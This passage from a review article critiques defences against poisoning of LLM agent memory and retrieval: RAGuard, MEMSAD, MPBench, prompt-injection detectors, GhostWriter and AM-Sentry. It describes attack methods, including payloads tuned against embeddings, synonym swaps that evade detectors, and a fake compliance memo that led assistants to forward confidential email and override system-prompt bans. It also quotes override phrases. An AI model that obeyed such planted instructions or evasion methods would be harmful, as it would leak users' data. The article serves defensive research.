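Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, address the averaging problem by scoring the two halves of a passage separately. Their method, RAGuard, filters at retrieval time. If the model normally receives five passages, RAGuard fetches 15, so that more genuine ones are available. It splits each passage $R$ into $R^{pre}$ and $R^{post}$, calculates the average $-\ln p$ of each half, written $f$, and computes three scores:

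$$PD(R) = f(R^{pre}) - f(R^{post})$$

$$PM(R) = \max\left(f(R^{pre}), f(R^{post})\right)$$

$$TS(R) = \mathrm{Sim}(E(Q), E(R))$$

The perplexity difference $PD$ is large when a strange opening is followed by fluent text, as when an attacker has optimised the opening against the retriever. Because $f$ is a natural logarithm, a difference of 1 means one half has about 2.7 times the perplexity of the other. If both halves are strange, the difference may be small, so $PM$ uses the value for the half with the higher perplexity. $TS$ measures how close the passage's embedding is to that of the question $Q$.

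The thresholds come from 1,000 texts sampled from the knowledge base. RAGuard removes a passage if its $PD$ is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample, or if its $PM$ or $TS$ is in the highest 2.5%. Together these rules could remove up to 10% of harmless passages. The model then receives the best five remaining passages.

Cheng and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of five datasets, with five poisoned texts per question. These are their figures for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions.

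| Filter | Poisoned texts missed | Harmless texts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 40.7% | 69.7% |
| Windowed perplexity | 29.2% | 20.4% |
| RAGuard | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Across the five datasets, RAGuard missed 3% to 8% of PoisonedRAG's texts and removed 2% to 10% of harmless ones. In the same researchers' tests, TrustRAG removed more than half of the harmless texts.

There are reasons to doubt these figures. Taken literally, the similarity rule would remove almost everything, because nearly any passage that a retriever picks out of millions is closer to the question than 97.5% of a random sample. The researchers must have calibrated it in some other way. The results for RAGuard's separate parts are also hard to reconcile with the main result. RAGuard removes a passage that fails any one test, so adding tests cannot reduce the number of harmless passages lost. Yet on MS-MARCO,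 a collection of web-search questions, the similarity test alone removed 13.5% of harmless passages, while the full method removed 3.9%. Perhaps the partial versions used different thresholds.

The paper includes two tests with reworded attacks, one using GPT-4's rewrites and the other using people's. On Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 4.8% of the GPT-4 rewrites and 1.7% of the human ones. The human rewrites were easier to catch than the original attacks. Neither test is very demanding. The prompt for GPT-4 was to write texts that lead other models to the attacker's intended answer, and it didn't mention RAGuard's scores.

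Kumar and Sahaym tested a much simpler change. They reimplemented RAGuard from its description, setting its thresholds on clean passages that the retriever had fetched, and it missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's passages. They then deleted the target question from the front of each passage and changed nothing else. The retriever still fetched 93% of the passages, but RAGuard now missed 76% of them. Much of its success had depended on the attack copying the question into its passages. This affects other research too, since at least 8 of the 21 published defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used poisoned text containing the question. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also describes RAGuard as having limited effectiveness on technical collections.

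The two perplexity scores could also be computed at write time, but the similarity score needs a question, which a new memory entry doesn't have yet. A one-sentence memory would have only a few words in each half, so one unusual name could decide the result.

### MEMSAD

Gowda's own detector, MEMSAD, gets round the missing question by comparing each candidate entry with recent ones. It runs at write time and takes about a millisecond. If $H$ is the set of recent queries, the score of a candidate $c$ is

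$$s(c) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H} \cos(E(c), E(q)) + \frac{1}{2|H|}\sum_{q \in H} \cos(E(c), E(q)).$$

The first half of the score responds to an entry aimed at one question, and the second half to an entry that matches many. MEMSAD scores a reference set of harmless entries, computes the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of those scores, and rejects a candidate when $s(c) > \hat\mu + 2\hat\sigma$.

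Gowda proves that, for a detector using only the closest query, any small continuous movement of an entry's embedding that lowers its detection score also lowers its similarity to that query. But an entry only has to rank among the top five to be retrieved, so an attacker whose entry is more similar than necessary can give up some similarity to evade the detector. Attackers also change words rather than moving the embedding directly, and swapping a word for a synonym may barely move the embedding.

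The main experiment used the 1,000 synthetic entries and a reference set of 50. The attacks were AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM, which uses a single interaction to plant text that matches a broad range of questions. They contributed 5, 10 and 15 poisoned entries, respectively. The first three result columns give true positive rates.

| Check | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM | False positive rate |
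|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rules for suspicious phrases | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Closeness to 16 fixed questions | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| MEMSAD | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The watermark alone achieves the same perfect score as the combination. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that the system adds to every entry it writes, so that it can reject any entry without one. This checks where an entry came from, not what it contains. It works in the simulation because the poisoned entries arrive unmarked. In the attacks that matter most for assistants, the assistant itself writes the poisoned entry and would mark it as genuine. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails when automatic storage bypasses it.

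The paper defines the combination inconsistently. In the main text, it is a weighted vote that excludes MEMSAD. According to the appendix, all the experiments rejected an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or the fixed-question check flagged it. Under this second definition, the false positive rate can't be lower than the fixed-question check's 0.01. The appendix also attributes the perfect result on MINJA to MEMSAD, although MEMSAD caught only 40% of MINJA's entries in this experiment. Without the watermark, MEMSAD and the fixed questions together would have caught all of AgentPoison's entries, between 40% and 47% of MINJA's and between 60% and 80% of InjecMEM's.

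The attack samples are very small. Even if the five AgentPoison entries were independent, catching all five would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%, at 95% confidence. Gowda repeated the experiment with five random arrangements of the memory, which varied the harmless entries and queries but added no new kinds of attack.

Calibration matters even more. MEMSAD caught every AgentPoison entry when the recent queries contained the trigger, but a defender who hasn't seen the attack doesn't know the trigger. In a separate calibration test, the false positive rate was 9% to 14% with queries from the right subject area, 37% when only half of them matched, and over 95% with random ones. If a user changes jobs or takes up a hobby, the detector could therefore reject many ordinary memories until it recalibrates.

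Gowda also tested reworded attacks, but only against MEMSAD. When an attacker who knew the threshold replaced about four or five words per entry with synonyms, between 80% and 100% of the entries got through, with no loss in retrieval. Adding a check on letter patterns raised detection of the reworded InjecMEM entries from 0% to 40% but did not change detection of the reworded MINJA entries.

Some memory systems remove unusual triggers without a filter. When Gowda ran the attacks on Mem0, whose language model rewrites text before storing it, AgentPoison's retrieval success fell from 100% to zero because the rewriting destroyed the trigger. Stores that keep raw text lack this protection, so statistical filters are more useful there. Rewriting can, however, preserve the meaning of a fluent false statement.

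The poisoned entries in these experiments were also fairly easy to recognise by reading. Gowda asked GPT-4o-mini to classify 20 poisoned and 50 harmless entries for each attack, and it made no mistakes. The poisoned entries contained phrases such as "override all safety checks", which an attacker could leave out.

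## MPBench: why wording does not separate attacks from ordinary memories

A screener that rejected anything phrased as a command, to catch attackers who avoid obviously suspicious phrases, would also block many of the memories that people want most. Users ask assistants to copy the finance team on invoices or to keep Friday afternoons free. Stored procedures consist almost entirely of commands, such as "export the sales table, then email it to the team".

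The table shows four entries that an office assistant might propose to store.

| Candidate entry | Where it came from | Attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Always copy the finance team on invoices | The user typed it | No |
| Always copy the audit team on invoices | A stranger's email, in which the "audit team" is the attacker | Yes |
| Anna now uses her Northfield address | Anna's own announcement | No |
| Anna now uses her Westbrook address | An attacker's announcement | Yes |

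A rule that blocks commands rejects both instructions and accepts both facts, so it gets half the entries wrong. The middle column would help, but a screener that receives only the entry's text doesn't have that information.

Filters for documents face the same difficulty. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) considered deleting every imperative sentence from the text an assistant reads, but rejected the idea because many imperatives are harmless, such as the tasks in an emailed to-do list for the week. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that most instructions in third-party text are useful, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

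Looking for suspicious words is no safer. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) assembled 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Each of the four open-source classifiers they tested correctly labeled fewer than 60% of these sentences as harmless.

### Six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to measure how often poisoned text reaches an agent's memory and how often detectors catch it. It contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case has a task for the agent, some external text containing a payload, the entry the attacker wants stored, and a later question meant to retrieve that entry. They generated the cases with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, using templates that fixed the kind of attack and the attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords. Only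 some of the harmless cases contain anything the agent should store.

The researchers ran the attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, a language-model judge checked whether any stored entry had the same meaning as the attacker's target.

| Attack class | Signal | Example of a payload | Stored on OpenClaw | Stored on HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
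| Explicit command | Strong | A command to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Conditional command | Strong | A command to save an exemption from two-factor verification if the user types "yes" | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Repetition before compaction | Strong | Several differently worded claims that two-factor verification is optional | 45.10% | 85.17% |
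| Planted fact | Weak | A network guide that sends readers to the attacker's site to re-enter WiFi credentials | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| False precedent | Weak | A log of a successful set-up that used a file from the attacker's site | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Planted procedure | Weak | A similar log, which the agent turns into a reusable routine | Not applicable | 58.33% |

The strong-signal and weak-signal labels separate attack classes more reliably than individual texts. Strong-signal payloads are supposed to contain markers such as "remember", and weak-signal ones to read like ordinary content. But the repetition example contains no command, and one of the planted facts includes "the user requires", which is on the researchers' list of strong markers.

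HERMES stored almost two thirds of the planted facts, while OpenClaw stored few of them. Dash and colleagues attribute this to HERMES's more permissive rules about what to save. HERMES also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to search its memory. Once stored, a planted fact changed later behaviour in 42% of cases on HERMES and 6% on OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates by the storage rates gives an overall success rate of about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw. A planted fact that a screener misses is therefore much more likely to affect HERMES. The benchmark does not measure how many useful facts OpenClaw failed to store because of its stricter rules.

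### Four detectors designed for prompt injection

Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against prompt injection, in which text an assistant reads redirects it during the current session.

PIGuard, originally named InjecGuard, is Li and Liu's 86-million-parameter classifier that labels a text as an attack or harmless. To make it less sensitive to individual words, Li and Liu tested a first version on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token is an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then added 1,000 harmless sentences containing flagged tokens to the training data.

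*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained model to label the tokens in a text that belong to instructions for an AI system, then deletes those tokens. It should keep "please pay by Friday", which addresses a person, and delete "summarise the inbox and send it to me", which addresses the assistant. It also deletes harmless instructions to an AI, on the principle that data shouldn't contain commands for a machine. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests, it reduced attack success against GPT-4o from 35% to 6%. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesises, without claiming to have shown it, that this kind of labelling could wrongly flag the "shall" of legal documents.

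DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, is an 8-billion-parameter model that rewrites external text. It takes the text and the user's current task, and removes instructions and anything irrelevant to the task.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It uses a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an injected prompt and, if so, to quote it. A program then finds the quoted words in the original and deletes them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean texts, but with GPT-3.5 it missed 60% of attacks. Adding a definition of "prompt injection" to GPT-3.5's instructions reduced the share of missed attacks to 16% but raised the false positive rate from almost zero to 11%.

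### What they caught on MPBench

The table gives the results on MPBench. The last two columns split the true positive rate by signal strength.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Strong signals caught | Weak signals caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
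| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor did best, with Llama 3.1 70B as its judge. Even so, if only 10 entries in 100,000 were attacks, it would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless entries. Its results are much worse on MPBench than on AgentDojo, but the two tests used different judges as well as different attacks, and either difference could have contributed to the drop. Llama 3.1 70B also wrote the test cases, and it is unclear whether this made them easier or harder for it to recognise.

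DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks. This may be because it removes whatever the current task doesn't need, while a memory is meant to be useful in a later task. If the user asks for a summary of a sales report, a note at the end about Anna's new phone number is irrelevant to the summary but still worth storing. CommandSans has a similar problem, because it deletes instructions to an AI even when the user would have approved them. Dash and colleagues don't explain how they turned deletions into a yes-or-no verdict. If removing a single word counted as a flag, both tools could have high false positive rates even if they removed little of the harmless text.

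Torres and colleagues found a similar gap between directives and descriptions when they tested their GhostWriter payloads. ChatGPT, asked to look for prompt injection, flagged 85% of the payloads worded as directives but only 6% of those worded as descriptions. The researchers noticed that it reacted to authoritative language. DataFilter detected none of the payloads. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) also reports that defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

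### Is the weakness structural?

Dash and colleagues judge that retraining the detectors on memory-poisoning data did not meaningfully improve them. They conclude that the weakness is structural and does not come from the choice of model or training data.

There is a good argument for a limit of this kind. Suppose a screener uses only the text of an entry, and let $F$ be the set of texts it flags. If $P_A(F)$ is the probability that an attack text falls in that set and $P_H(F)$ the probability that a harmless one does, then

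$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = P_A(F) - P_H(F) \le \max_S \left[P_A(S) - P_H(S)\right],$$

where $S$ ranges over all possible sets of texts. The right-hand side measures how different the two kinds of text are. If attackers word their false announcements exactly as honest colleagues word true ones, it is zero. Any screener that catches 80% of the false address changes will then also block 80% of the genuine ones, however capable the model behind it.

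The MPBench results don't show that the detectors have reached such a limit. PromptArmor flagged 42.50% of weak-signal attacks and 1.00% of harmless texts, so the two kinds of text must differ by at least 41.5 percentage points on this measure. The network guide, for example, contains no suspicious phrasing, but it asks people to enter their WiFi credentials on an unfamiliar website, and a person who considered that request might well object to it. Dash and colleagues call weak-signal payloads semantically indistinguishable from legitimate content. That description fits Anna's false address better than it fits the network guide.

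The retraining results are also more mixed than the paper's conclusion implies. CommandSans improved on both measures, and its false positive rate fell from 45.00% to 8.67%. PIGuard caught far more weak-signal attacks after retraining, but slightly fewer strong-signal ones. A lower threshold can't explain this, because it would catch at least as many of both, so PIGuard must have learned something about weak-signal text. It may have learned the style of the model that wrote the cases, in which case the gain would disappear on text from other sources. Its false positive rate also rose sixteenfold, so the retrained version would be worse for many uses.

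Dash and colleagues don't report how much data they used for retraining or how they adapted PromptArmor, and they tried only one version of each. Their results show that a modest effort didn't solve the problem, but leave open what more data or a better judge would achieve. The test also seems to have been small. Almost all the percentages for these three detectors are multiples of 1/300, and they fit a sample of 180 strong-signal attacks, 120 weak-signal attacks and 300 harmless texts. If that is right, PromptArmor wrongly flagged three of the 300 harmless texts, and the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is 0.2% to 2.9%.

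The researchers acknowledge two limitations that affect the storage rates more than the detector results, and neither explains why a detector missed a planted fact. Both agents used the same model, and another model might save more or less. When a payload came through email, Slack or a web page, the agent received it in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed assistant that reads its own email may not get such a label, so it might store more of these payloads.

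*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) tested more directly whether better models help. It compared blunt payloads, such as a command to ignore previous instructions and recommend selling a stock, with payloads written in the style of the surrounding document. In an earnings report, the disguised version argued that rising costs made "sell" the appropriate recommendation. The detector was a language model whose prompt included three examples of blunt attacks and two clean documents. It examined documents that an agent reads during a task, before any decision about storing them.

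| Model used as detector | Blunt payloads caught | Disguised payloads caught | Disguised payloads caught after adding three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% | 90.4% |

Three extra examples closed most of the gap for the more capable model but little of it for the small one. This suggests that plausible wording does not always defeat a detector. But Pai did not report a false positive rate, and the improved Gemini detector might also flag an honest analyst's conclusion that a stock is worth selling.

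The Llama detector's confidence score was high in 118 of the 122 cases where it missed a disguised payload, so sending only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have caught almost none of these misses. Pai also tried Llama Guard 3, a classifier for content such as violence and hate speech. It caught none of the disguised payloads, which is unsurprising because they contain no such content.

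### A false compliance memo

Company policy is a convenient disguise for malicious instructions because employees expect it to contain commands. When experts tried to defeat CommandSans in a test, one of their 360 submissions succeeded by rewording its instructions as third-party compliance rules. Das and colleagues acknowledge this kind of rewording as a limitation of their approach.

Leong (2026) tested this disguise in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*. A knowledge base held a false memo that cited a real financial regulation and required employees to forward all outgoing email to an external "audit monitor". In the first session, the user asked the assistant to find the company's compliance rules and save them. Three sessions later, the user asked it to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack counted as successful if the assistant sent confidential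 material to the attacker.

Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs across nine open models. That figure is weak evidence about models in general, because Leong chose the nine from models that had completed the attack every time in an earlier trial.

Two of the defences, a classifier and a language-model judge, examined documents as the assistant retrieved them from the knowledge base, before it could save anything. Each examined the memo 360 times and never removed it, which amounts to one failure repeated many times. Neither was a strong test of screening, since the classifier had learned from only 60 examples, and the judge had just 1.5 billion parameters and gave no reasons for its verdicts.

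Leong tested two more defences that filtered the user's request, which contained nothing malicious. Another defence added security rules to the system prompt, including a ban on emailing addresses that the user had not provided. It lowered attack success only to 77.8%, because seven of the nine models treated the memo as a mandatory regulation that overrode the ban. The last defence removed the tool for reading stored memories. This stopped the attack on eight models but made it succeed on the ninth, which had previously refused to send the email. Without the tool, that model found the memo in the knowledge base again and obeyed it.

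None of the six defences checked entries before storage, and the assistants used their save tool in all 2,520 attack runs. Such a check would have had difficulty because one model usually stored the forwarding rule and the attacker's address as separate entries, and the address alone looks like an ordinary contact.

Two newer models handled the memo much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read it in 100 runs and never saved the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved an entry in all 100 runs, but each was a warning about the attack. The memo's official style evidently didn't fully hide the attack from a capable model, perhaps because sending every email to an outside address is suspicious in itself.

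### Who said it, and what it would allow

The two instructions about invoices came from different sources, and the first would send invoices to colleagues while the second would send them outside the company. A screener with this information could admit the first and hold the second for the user to confirm.

The person who prompts the assistant to save an entry may not have written its content, as in the attack on Gemini. In Leong's experiment, the user asked the assistant to save compliance rules but had never seen the rule in the memo. The screener therefore has to check who wrote the content. It has to use the system's own records for this, because an attacker can write "the user has requested" in any document.

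The harm an entry can do depends on the actions available to the assistant. A preference for short answers can do little harm whoever wrote it, but an entry that redirects email, skips a login check or names a site for entering passwords could do a great deal, even if it reads like a routine statement of fact. Dash and colleagues recommend, but did not test, precise rules about what an agent may store, a record of where each entry came from, and checks of stored entries against the actions and internet addresses the agent is permitted to use.

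Even with both kinds of information, the two entries about Anna remain difficult. Both come from outside the conversation and would send her mail to a new address. A screener could recognise that the change is sensitive, but it would still need evidence about which address is hers.

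## AM-Sentry: a language model that scores each proposed memory

A language model can consider who sent an entry and what harm it might do, as well as how it reads. Torres and colleagues use one this way in AM-Sentry, their defence against GhostWriter, the attack that uses email to plant a false address for a colleague. In two of AM-Sentry's three admission policies, a language model scores several properties of each proposed entry, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a decision. Because the formulas are public, anyone can work out which entries they would admit.

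### GhostWriter's emails and invitations

GhostWriter's messages arrive as emails or calendar invitations. Torres and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios, each in a directive and a descriptive version. Each scenario has one of four aims: to feed the assistant false information, to make it disclose private information, to have it secretly pass information to an outsider, or to make it exceed its permissions. In one example, the directive version orders the user to copy an outside address on all outgoing correspondence. The descriptive version introduces Mallory, who owns that address, as a new colleague who handles records, and politely asks the user to include her.

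The planted entry has to match a request that the attacker can't see in advance. The attacker therefore sorts a public collection of business emails into topics, picks the topic $T$ closest to the request they hope for, and scores the payload $p$ by its average similarity to the texts in that topic:

$$\mathrm{Score}(p,T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q \in T} \cos(E(p), E(q)).$$

The attacker keeps rewriting the payload, saving each version that scores higher, until the score passes a threshold. In the experiments, the attacker's embedding model $E$ differed from the one the agents used, so the attacker did not need to know theirs.

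The researchers tested five memory designs: A-MEM, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS (which divides memory into short-, medium- and long-term stores) and ExpeL (which stores plans that worked in the past instead of facts). They ran each design with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every agent first built a memory from 32 emails and calendar events covering a simulated working week, and the researchers restored that memory before each scenario. They ran each scenario five times.

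Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the payloads. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite text before storing it, sometimes lost the payload. The planted entry then changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases on average. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL with Llama. Torres and colleagues describe this as activation after retrieval, but it is unclear whether the 60% is a share of all attacks or only of those whose entry the agent retrieved. The two readings would differ little for GPT and DeepSeek, where retrieval averaged about 94%, but more for Mem0 and ExpeL with the other two models, where retrieval fell as low as 57%.

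Tuning the payload seems to matter a great deal. An ordinary prompt-injection text from AgentDojo reached memory about as often as GhostWriter's payloads, but it changed behaviour in a later session at most 16.7% of the time, partly because the agents rarely retrieved it.

### Three ways to ask the judge

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to rate or decide on something, in this case a candidate entry. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write its output as $R = P_\theta(X, C)$, where $X$ is the text under evaluation, $C$ the instructions and criteria, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Like other write-time checks, the judge does not see the later request, and this is also true in the tests in *MemPoison* (2026).

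AM-Sentry's loosest policy, S1, stores any entry that the judge classifies as likely to be useful, so it is not really a security check. Torres and colleagues compare their policies with A-MAC, a method that also selects for usefulness. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes A-MAC as combining simple rules with one model-generated rating of an entry's utility.

The second policy, S2, asks for four scores between 0 and 1.

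| Field | Scoring guide |
|---|---|
| Origin, $o$ | User's own statement 1.0; internal message 0.8; client's message 0.5; untrusted message 0.2; unknown 0.0 |
| Trust, $r$ | High 1.0; medium 0.5; low 0.0 |
| Type, $t$ | Instruction 1.0; workflow 0.7; preference 0.5; contact information 0.1; fact 0.0 |
| Utility, $u$ | Essential 1.0; moderately useful 0.5; not useful 0.0 |

A program then calculates the entry's usefulness $U$ and vulnerability $V$:

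$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o).$$

S2 admits the entry if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$.

### Five entries under S2

The table below applies these rules to five entries an office assistant might propose, and assumes that the judge rates every entry as essential. The scores are calculated from the scoring guide, not taken from the experiments, and a real judge could choose different ones.

| Candidate entry | $o$ | $r$ | $t$ | $U$ | $V$ | Decision |
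|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction to copy the finance team on invoices | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Admit |
| Stranger's instruction to copy the "audit team" | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | Reject |
| Stranger's notice of a new address for Anna | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.08 | Admit |
| Stranger's message presenting the "audit team" step as an existing workflow | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.56 | Admit |
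| Client's instruction to copy a new contact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | Admit |

S2 gets the first two entries right, but it also admits the false address, because contact information has such a low type score that its source has little effect. A false fact has a vulnerability of zero regardless of its source. Of the 25 combinations of type and origin in the guide, the vulnerability rule rejects only three: an instruction from an untrusted source, an instruction from an unknown source, and a workflow from an unknown source.

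Low trust does not block an entry either, because anything the judge rates as essential has a usefulness of at least 0.6, even with a trust score of zero. If the judge rates Anna's address as only moderately useful, $U$ drops to 0.3 and S2 rejects it. The decision therefore depends on how useful the address would be if it were true, and a colleague's current address is plainly useful to an assistant that sends email.

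The experimental results fit this arithmetic. S2 still stored 70% to 84% of descriptive payloads with Gemini, and 71% in the best case with GPT. With DeepSeek, it did about as well as S1 and sometimes worse. Torres and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's rejections to its low ratings of the attack emails' usefulness, which suggests that the vulnerability rule caused few of them. They don't publish the scores for individual entries, so this explanation remains an inference.

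### S3 and the user's own instructions

The strictest policy, S3, has a judge score each entry on seven items.

| Item | Scores 1.0 | Scores 0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, $s_1$ | No potential for harm | Could change the agent's behaviour |
| Sensitivity, $s_2$ | Contains no sensitive data | Overrides sensitive data |
| Source trust, $s_3$ | The user | An untrusted outsider |
| Contradiction, $s_4$ | No conflicts | Contradicts several other memories |
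| Instruction, $s_5$ | Informative | Directive |
| Verifiability, $s_6$ | Verifiable | Unverifiable |
| Justification, $s_7$ | Clear future use | Apparently useless |

For source trust, an internal contact scores 0.8 and a client 0.3. If the vulnerability score is below 0.6, S3 rejects the entry immediately. Otherwise a program combines the other six items:

$$F = 0.6 \cdot \frac{s_2 + s_3}{2} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{s_4 + s_5 + s_6 + s_7}{4}.$$

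S3 rejects the entry if $F$ is below 0.4. Otherwise, a second judge receives the seven scores and the system's record of the source, and checks for signs that the text manipulated the first judge. For example, the first judge might have given a stranger's email the score for a message from the user. S3 also rejects the entry if the second judge finds reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The immediate rejection could block a user's own standing instructions. "Always copy the finance team on invoices" is meant to change the agent's behaviour, which scores 0.0 under the guide, so S3 would reject it before checking who wrote it. But the same instruction also has little potential for harm, which scores 1.0. Because an instruction can fit both ends of the scale, the judge has to choose between them.

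The remaining formula would not be a problem, because with top marks for sensitivity and source trust, the instruction has an $F$ of at least 0.6 even if it scores zero on everything else. An obvious fix would be to exempt text the user wrote from the immediate rejection, provided the system reliably records who wrote it. Torres and colleagues did not test this case, because their simulated week contained only emails and calendar events.

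A genuine change of address poses a similar problem. The researchers intend the vulnerability item to catch content that could redirect communications, and Anna's real announcement would redirect them just as a false one would. S3 could therefore block GhostWriter's address attack by refusing all address changes from email. The test week included information that changed over time, such as postponed meetings, but the published averages don't show what happened to genuine address changes.

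Less sensitive falsehoods can pass. Suppose a stranger falsely writes that a deadline has moved, and the first judge finds no potential for harm and no sensitive data. The entry gets zero for source trust and verifiability, 0.5 for contradicting one earlier memory, and full marks on the other items. Its $F$ is 0.55, so S3 sends it to the second judge, which has no grounds to reject it if the first judge recorded the source correctly.

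### What the policies stopped, and what they cost

AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them. The retrieval screen drops an entry that is irrelevant to the current request, contradicts trusted information, or comes from an untrusted outsider and makes claims nobody can verify. It also drops directives unless they come from a trusted source.

The table gives results for the descriptive payloads, which were the hardest to detect. The second column shows how many payloads were stored without the retrieval screen, and the third shows how many attacks changed the agent's behaviour with the screen on.

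| Policy | Payloads stored, no screen | Behaviour changed, with screen |
|---|---|---|
| A-MAC | 84% on average; 54% at the lowest | Not tested |
| S1 | GPT about 97%; DeepSeek about 80%; Gemini nearly all | Similar to S2; no average given |
| S2 | Gemini 70–84%; GPT 71% at the lowest; DeepSeek similar to S1 | Similar to S1; no average given |
| S3 | 15% on average with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini; 77% with Llama | Below 12% with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini; 20% with Llama |

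Llama stored fewer payloads under S1 than under S2, but only because it also rejected many legitimate entries. Under S3 it handled the long checklist poorly. The judge apparently used the same model as the agent in each test, so the results don't show whether a small agent with a more capable judge would be safe.

Torres and colleagues don't report how often each policy alone prevented a change in behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much the retrieval screen added. If S3 stores 15% of payloads and 60% of those take effect, about 9% of attacks succeed without the retrieval screen, which is below the reported 12%. The screen may add little to S3 with a capable model, although the payloads that S3 stores may not be typical. It probably helped more with Llama, and with S1 and S2, which store most payloads.

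To measure utility, the researchers asked each agent questions about the simulated week and gave it tasks, some of which depended on information that had changed. For A-MEM, they report that answers matched the reference answers almost as closely as before. The F1 score, which measures this match from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models when they used S3 or the retrieval screen. DeepSeek's score barely changed, but Llama's fell step by step from S1 onwards. A-MAC, which relies less on a language model, preserved Llama's answers much better.

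Results on other measures were mixed. S2 sometimes scored higher than the undefended agent when a GPT judge graded the answers. With GPT as the agent's model, the share of correct tool calls dropped under S1 but generally rose as the policies became stricter. ExpeL, however, tended to lose utility under the stricter policies.

These averages come from one invented week with 32 events, and the paper gives no false positive rate for individual entries. A policy could drop a few important memories without changing the average much. The retrieval screen might also drop a standing instruction such as "always reply in French", even if it came from the user, because it is not directly relevant to a request to summarise a report.

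### A trust score that measured confidence

Sunil and colleagues, who repeated the MINJA attack on a hospital-records agent, also tested a gate that gives each candidate entry a single trust score. A guard model first assesses whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. A program then adjusts the score by checking the answer against the dataset's labels, looking for dangerous code, and searching for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another. It can also rerun the code in an isolated environment. The gate stores an entry only if it scores high enough and fails no critical check.

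Checking answers against labels works in a test, but a hospital would rarely have the correct answer before asking its agent. The guard also used the same model as the agent, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the other.

Sunil and colleagues tested the gate on 101 attack queries, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate scored 23 candidate entries, none above 0.4, and rejected them all, including harmless ones. The memory was free of attacks only because nothing was stored. The gate recorded rejections for only two of the attack queries, and the researchers believe that an earlier filter stopped many of the others.

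With Gemini, the gate stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect trust score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were attacks. The paper doesn't break down the 69 rejections. If each attack query produced one candidate, the gate did little better than chance, rejecting 47 of 101 attacks (47%) and 22 of 50 harmless entries (44%).

The poisoned entries contained the label "Knowledge:", one of the phrases the researchers say their input filter looks for. The researchers don't explain why the entries passed. *Utility Under Attack* describes instructions of this kind as visible to the gate, which is hard to reconcile with the 54 that passed.

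Sunil and colleagues conclude that the gate acted as a "confidence filter" because it admitted any entry the model had high confidence in. The design also includes a retrieval-time filter that lowers each entry's trust score as the entry ages and excludes entries below a threshold. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.5, the filter excluded none of the 82 stored entries because they had all started with a score of 1.0.

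### The attacker's text reaches the judge
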